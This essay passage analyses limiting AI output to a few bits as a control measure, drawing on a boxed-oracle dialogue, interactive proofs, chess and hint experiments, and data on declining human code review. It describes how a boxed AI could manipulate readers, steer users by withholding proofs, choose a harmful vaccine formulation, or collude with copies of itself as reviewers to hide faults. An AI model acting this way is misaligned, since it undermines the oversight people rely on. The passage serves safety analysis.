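Debate lets the checker read very little while the AIs write a great deal. A stricter limit lets almost nothing the AI writes leave the box, and what does leave may not be useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky explored an extreme version of this limit in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. One speaker keeps proposing safer designs, and the other looks for faults in them.

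### An Oracle that can only confirm theorems

The proposer starts with an AI that only answers questions. The critic replies that this AI would be safe only if its builders had given it exactly that goal, and that it would achieve less than an AI that could act in the world and protect people from dangerous AIs. The proposer then moves the computer to a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link, and runs the AI inside three layers of simulation. The critic answers that the AI could still manipulate whoever reads its answers, and that it might learn a lot about people from its own code even if nobody told it about them.

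Next, the proposer limits the AI's answers to a few bits, sent at fixed times, and suggests asking it which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. The critic objects that nobody could trust the answer, because the AI might pick the policy that helps a hostile AI take over later.

In the final design, people write down a theorem beforehand. The AI looks for a proof from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and sends it to a verifier. Nobody reads the proof. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 for anything else, and a thermite charge then destroys the verifier. The AI can affect the output only by choosing whether to supply a proof when one exists, since the output is always 0 for a theorem that has no proof.

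The critic agrees that this might work but calls it useless. The proposer suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the critic asks how the answer would save the world. Some fields of mathematics might advance by decades, but the critic expects MIRI's own research to advance by only a week or a month, because its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems they need. The AI could suggest theorems itself, but that would give it a rich channel for influencing how people design future AIs.

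The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026 supports part of this argument, since a single bit would have taught mathematicians even less than the full proof did. But Yudkowsky sets a very high standard by asking whether the Oracle could prevent a catastrophe, and a short answer can be useful without meeting it. For example, a chip maker would pay well for a reliable yes or no on whether a circuit ever gives a wrong result.

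### Extracting a whole design

The chip maker might also want the AI to design the circuit. A commenter on Arbital's page pointed out that users can recover a full solution through yes-or-no questions, asking whether one exists that starts with 1, whether one exists that starts with 0, and so on.

With ordinary proofs, the AI could still influence the result. Suppose the valid designs are 011, 101 and 110, and the users ask whether any valid design starts with 0. An AI that prefers 101 can steer them away from 011 by withholding the proof that one does. The users then ask about designs that start with 1 and get a confirmed "yes".

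A 2022 proposal aims to close this gap with interactive proofs. The AI and the verifier exchange all their messages inside the box, and only the verdict leaves. In principle, this lets the AI prove its answer, whether "yes" or "no", to any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that perfect debaters could also settle. The messages can be long because no person reads them.

Users can then ask for the shortest valid design, or the first alphabetically if several are equally short. In the example, the verifier confirms that some valid design starts with 0, that none starts with 00, and that 010 is not valid, so the answer must be 011. For a design of up to 1,000 bits, finding the shortest length would take about ten questions, and finding the contents would take one more per bit. The users could receive 1,000 bits without letting the AI choose any of them.

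One reader objected that a verdict of 1 shows only that a problem has a solution, which may still be extremely hard to find. The proposal's author replied that repeated questions could extract the solution too. That answers the reader's objection in principle, but somebody still has to state the problem mathematically. The author expected the method to find proofs, software that meets a specification, and ways to break ciphers. It might also design molecular machines, but the author wasn't sure that anyone could write an exact description of what such machines should do. To that extent, the proposal doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection.

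The AI can still steer its users by refusing to answer, which the author considered a potentially fatal problem. Users could choose all their questions in advance, but they would need a workable plan before they started. It's also unclear how much extra computation an AI would need to convince the verifier after solving the problem.

### Relativity in 65 characters

People can't state most practical questions formally, so they would have to accept some bits without proof. In aphyer's thought experiment, the longest safe message is somewhere between 1 and 140,000 bits.

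To judge what a message in that range could achieve, aphyer imagines sending relativity to the scientists of 1850. The message has 65 characters. It defines c as the speed of light, gives the formula

y = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

and adds that all lengths scale down by y. At 8 bits per character, it takes 520 bits. A commenter called this wasteful and thought that 14 words, or about 137 bits, might be enough.

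aphyer guesses that the message would have helped, but probably not very much. Nobody in 1850 could have tested it directly. By this formula, a train 100 metres long travelling at 30 metres per second shrinks by half a trillionth of a metre, about a two-hundredth of the width of an atom. Physicists also believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, so they would probably have read v as speed through the ether. The message does not correct that mistake, and it leaves out the effect of motion on time. Its main value would have been as a reason to study the speed of light more closely. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the speed of light in different directions in 1887, and a physicist who trusted the message might have tried it sooner.

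A shorter code works only if its readers can decode it. aphyer points out that physicists designing a code in 1850 might not have included a term for the speed of light, because they did not know how important it was. People listing the permitted answers for a superhuman AI have the same problem, since the most valuable answer may be one nobody thought to include.

Doctors in 1850 could have gained more from far fewer bits. Cholera had just killed tens of thousands of people in England, and doctors disagreed about how it spread. If they had listed eight possible causes, the answer "drinking water" would have taken 3 bits. John Snow had argued for that cause in 1849, so it could have been on the list. A town could have tested the answer by boiling the water in some streets and comparing deaths there with deaths in other streets.

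Another commenter doubted that such a range of useful and safe messages exists. aphyer had said that he would not play even noughts and crosses against the AI for the fate of the human race, and this commenter argued that an answer flexible enough to solve a problem people couldn't solve themselves must be riskier than that game. This is a serious objection to asking for new ideas. It is weaker in the cholera case, where people already had the right idea and needed help choosing it, and where a wrong answer would have wasted some fuel and a few weeks.

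### Choosing which experiment to run

A third commenter applied the same reasoning to vaccines. Researchers have ten formulations of a two-dose COVID-19 vaccine and can leave 1 to 12 weeks between doses. They ask the AI which combination would minimise the risk of death from infection over the following year. The AI answers "6 8", meaning formulation 6 with eight weeks between doses. There are 120 combinations, so the answer carries 6.9 bits.

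The researchers test that combination in a clinical trial before offering it to the public. If they distrust the AI, they also test their own best guess. A good answer could spare them more than a hundred trials, while a bad one wastes one trial and causes some delay. Short answers are most valuable in cases like this, where running every experiment would be very expensive but confirming one result is affordable.

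The trial must be able to detect harm as well as benefit. Suppose formulation 6 works well but causes a fatal reaction in one person out of 50,000. If 15,000 people receive it in the trial, there is a 74 percent chance that none of them will have the reaction. Researchers who picked a formulation at random would choose this one a tenth of the time, but a hostile AI could choose it every time. The trial is good at detecting a useless vaccine but could easily miss a rare side effect, so researchers would still have to monitor patients afterwards.

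### Measured gains from short advice

Chess gives an unusually clear measure of how much a few bits can help. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two chess programs play each other at a level somewhat past that of a human beginner. A third program, stronger than the world champion, could suggest a few moves to White. Without help, White averaged about 0.51 points per game, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

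| Moves suggested | At random moments | When the immediate gain was large enough | When waiting was unlikely to gain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |

A typical position has roughly 30 legal moves, so naming one takes about 5 bits. Choosing one moment out of 40 takes about 5 more. Almost all the benefit depended on that choice of moment, so an output limit would have to count the timing too. People are worse than these programs at turning an advantage into a win, so Keren roughly estimates that one well-timed move would raise a human player's average to 0.63. The adviser was honest, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage one bad suggestion could do at the right moment.

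Language models can also go wrong at just a few points. In *Efficient Thought Space Exploration Through Strategic Intervention*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) examined a solution about 500 tokens long and found only three tokens where a small model's own choice led it to a wrong answer. They then had a model about ten times larger supply hints of 16 or 32 tokens at the points where hints would help most, and the small model completed the solutions.

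On a collection of competition mathematics problems, the small model's accuracy rose from 53.0 to 63.2 percent with hints, but it also had five attempts at each problem. Five attempts without hints, followed by a vote, reached 59.8 percent, so the hints account for only about 3 points of the improvement. The larger model scored 75.4 percent alone, so most of its advantage did not carry over through the hints. When the researchers varied the length of the hints, they saw the largest gain between 1 and 4 tokens. Four tokens carry about 15 bits at the average rate for English, although the larger model also influenced where the hints went and how the votes counted.

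More advice doesn't always help. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that giving a model a few steps of reasoning as hints let it solve another 23 to 33 percent of problems. But for most problems, adding more steps sometimes turned a success back into a failure. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that when small models wrote hints for themselves, longer hints were associated with smaller gains and often contained repetition and invented material.

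Anthropic sells a version of this arrangement, in which a cheaper model does the work and can consult a stronger one. The advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens, or about 1,500 to 2,600 bits. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that advice raised the score of its Haiku model from 19.7 to 41.2 percent on a test of finding information on the web. Another model, Sonnet, gained only 2.7 points on a programming test. These are the company's own figures, and the programming comparison also changed other settings. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* recommends the arrangement for long tasks in which most steps are mechanical but an excellent plan is crucial. The advice is therefore often a short plan that the weaker model has to judge, which makes it less safe than a hint the model could check.

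An adviser can also be valuable without being more intelligent than the model it helps. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write advice for larger ones, with no limit on its length. On income tax problems, advice raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2 to 85.6 percent, although the test set had only 25 problems. The adviser had learned which advice helped the larger model by practicing on similar problems. Before that training, its advice lowered the accuracy of another model, GPT-4.1 mini, from 64.8 to 52.0 percent. With the trained adviser, GPT-4.1 mini reached 76.8 percent.

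Bad hints are also hard to trace. According to *Unspoken Hints* (2025), correct hints helped most on difficult problems and incorrect ones lowered accuracy. When a correct hint was just the answer, it improved accuracy but often appeared in less than 10 percent of the models' explanations. So a checker may not learn from an assistant's explanation that an untrusted adviser influenced the result.

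These experiments show that 10 or 15 well-placed bits can make a noticeable difference. The tasks had known answers or clear scores, and the receivers were mostly programs. The experiments provide much less evidence that a few bits would help a government choose a policy.

### What people already let AIs write

Software companies accept far longer outputs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the main work took 11 days. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral source.

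The change added more than a million lines. Even at 10 bits per line, that is 10 million bits, about 70 times the length of the lost AI-box conversation. Reading it at one line per second, 40 hours a week, would take about seven weeks.

Sumner did not rely on reading all the code. The old program defined what the new one should do, and Bun already had tests containing about a million checks. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, assuming it was wrong and without seeing the reasons behind it. In one case, they found plausible-looking code that had passed the compiler's checks but would have released memory while another component was still using it.

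Like the review of the hospital plan, this protects better against accidental faults than against a hostile author. Reviewers that are copies of the author might also deliberately ignore a fault. Nothing in Sumner's account suggests that this happened, but his method would not reliably detect it.

When a company produces this much code every day, people check less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to its software).

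| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| Share that a person reviewed with written comments | about 39 percent | about 21 percent |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19 percent | about 84 percent |

There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. By the end, AI wrote about 90 percent of the changes.

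The developers chose when and how much to use AI, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. They found no sudden drop in quality. For example, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this measure would miss faults nobody had noticed yet.

Human review has declined at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. That gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between contributors. Among the accounts the paper calls fleet operators, however, the review rate fell from about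 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

### Why limits tend to widen

Commenters on the boxed-AI thought experiment repeatedly objected that a company limiting its AI to ten bits per answer would fall behind rivals that let theirs write whole programs. One expected a race toward weaker security even if every AI started out in a secure box, because people rarely leave a competitive advantage unused. Individual employees also face pressure to use AI. He et al. note that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of its staff, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who had not adopted the tools.

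A company can gain by relaxing a limit even when the world loses. Suppose a higher limit would earn a company $100 million but add a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident costing the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $1 billion, ten times the gain. But if the company is worth $10 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 million. It would make money by relaxing the limit, and so would each of its rivals. A law or an agreement that applied to all of them could remove this incentive, if someone could check that they complied.

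People can also loosen the limits without any competitive pressure. One commenter thought that an AI restricted to forecasting rain could never persuade anyone to release it, but that people who found its forecasts useful would want to ask it about more and more. Each extension would look small compared with the last. The commenter compared this to drug addiction, where a person who could easily stop after the first dose has little reason to refuse the second. People may recognise the threat only after the AI has enough influence to get the next restriction removed.

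### Limits for a few decisions

Competition is a strong argument against limiting everything an AI writes, but a weaker one against limiting its output on a few decisions. A vaccine company could use AI freely for correspondence and routine software and still allow only 6.9 bits from an untrusted model when choosing a formulation. The limit would barely slow the company down, because the clinical trial takes much longer than writing the list of formulations.

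Limiting an AI's output to a short answer suits choices from a list if people can write good options themselves, a mistake would do serious harm, and there is time to test the answer. Choosing a dam design could qualify if independent engineers checked every design on the list. A limit would not suit translating half a million lines of code, because users need the translated code itself.

Concentrating on a few decisions would also let people save their attention for them. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer check. A company that followed this advice could check routine changes with automated tests and give its best reviewers several days for a choice that might endanger lives.

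The arrangement works only if the company separates the restricted decision from the AI's other work. If the same AI wrote the software that analyses the trial, it could favour formulation 6 a second time through a small error in the analysis. The researchers would still receive a 6.9-bit answer, but the AI would also have influenced their decision through thousands of lines of code.
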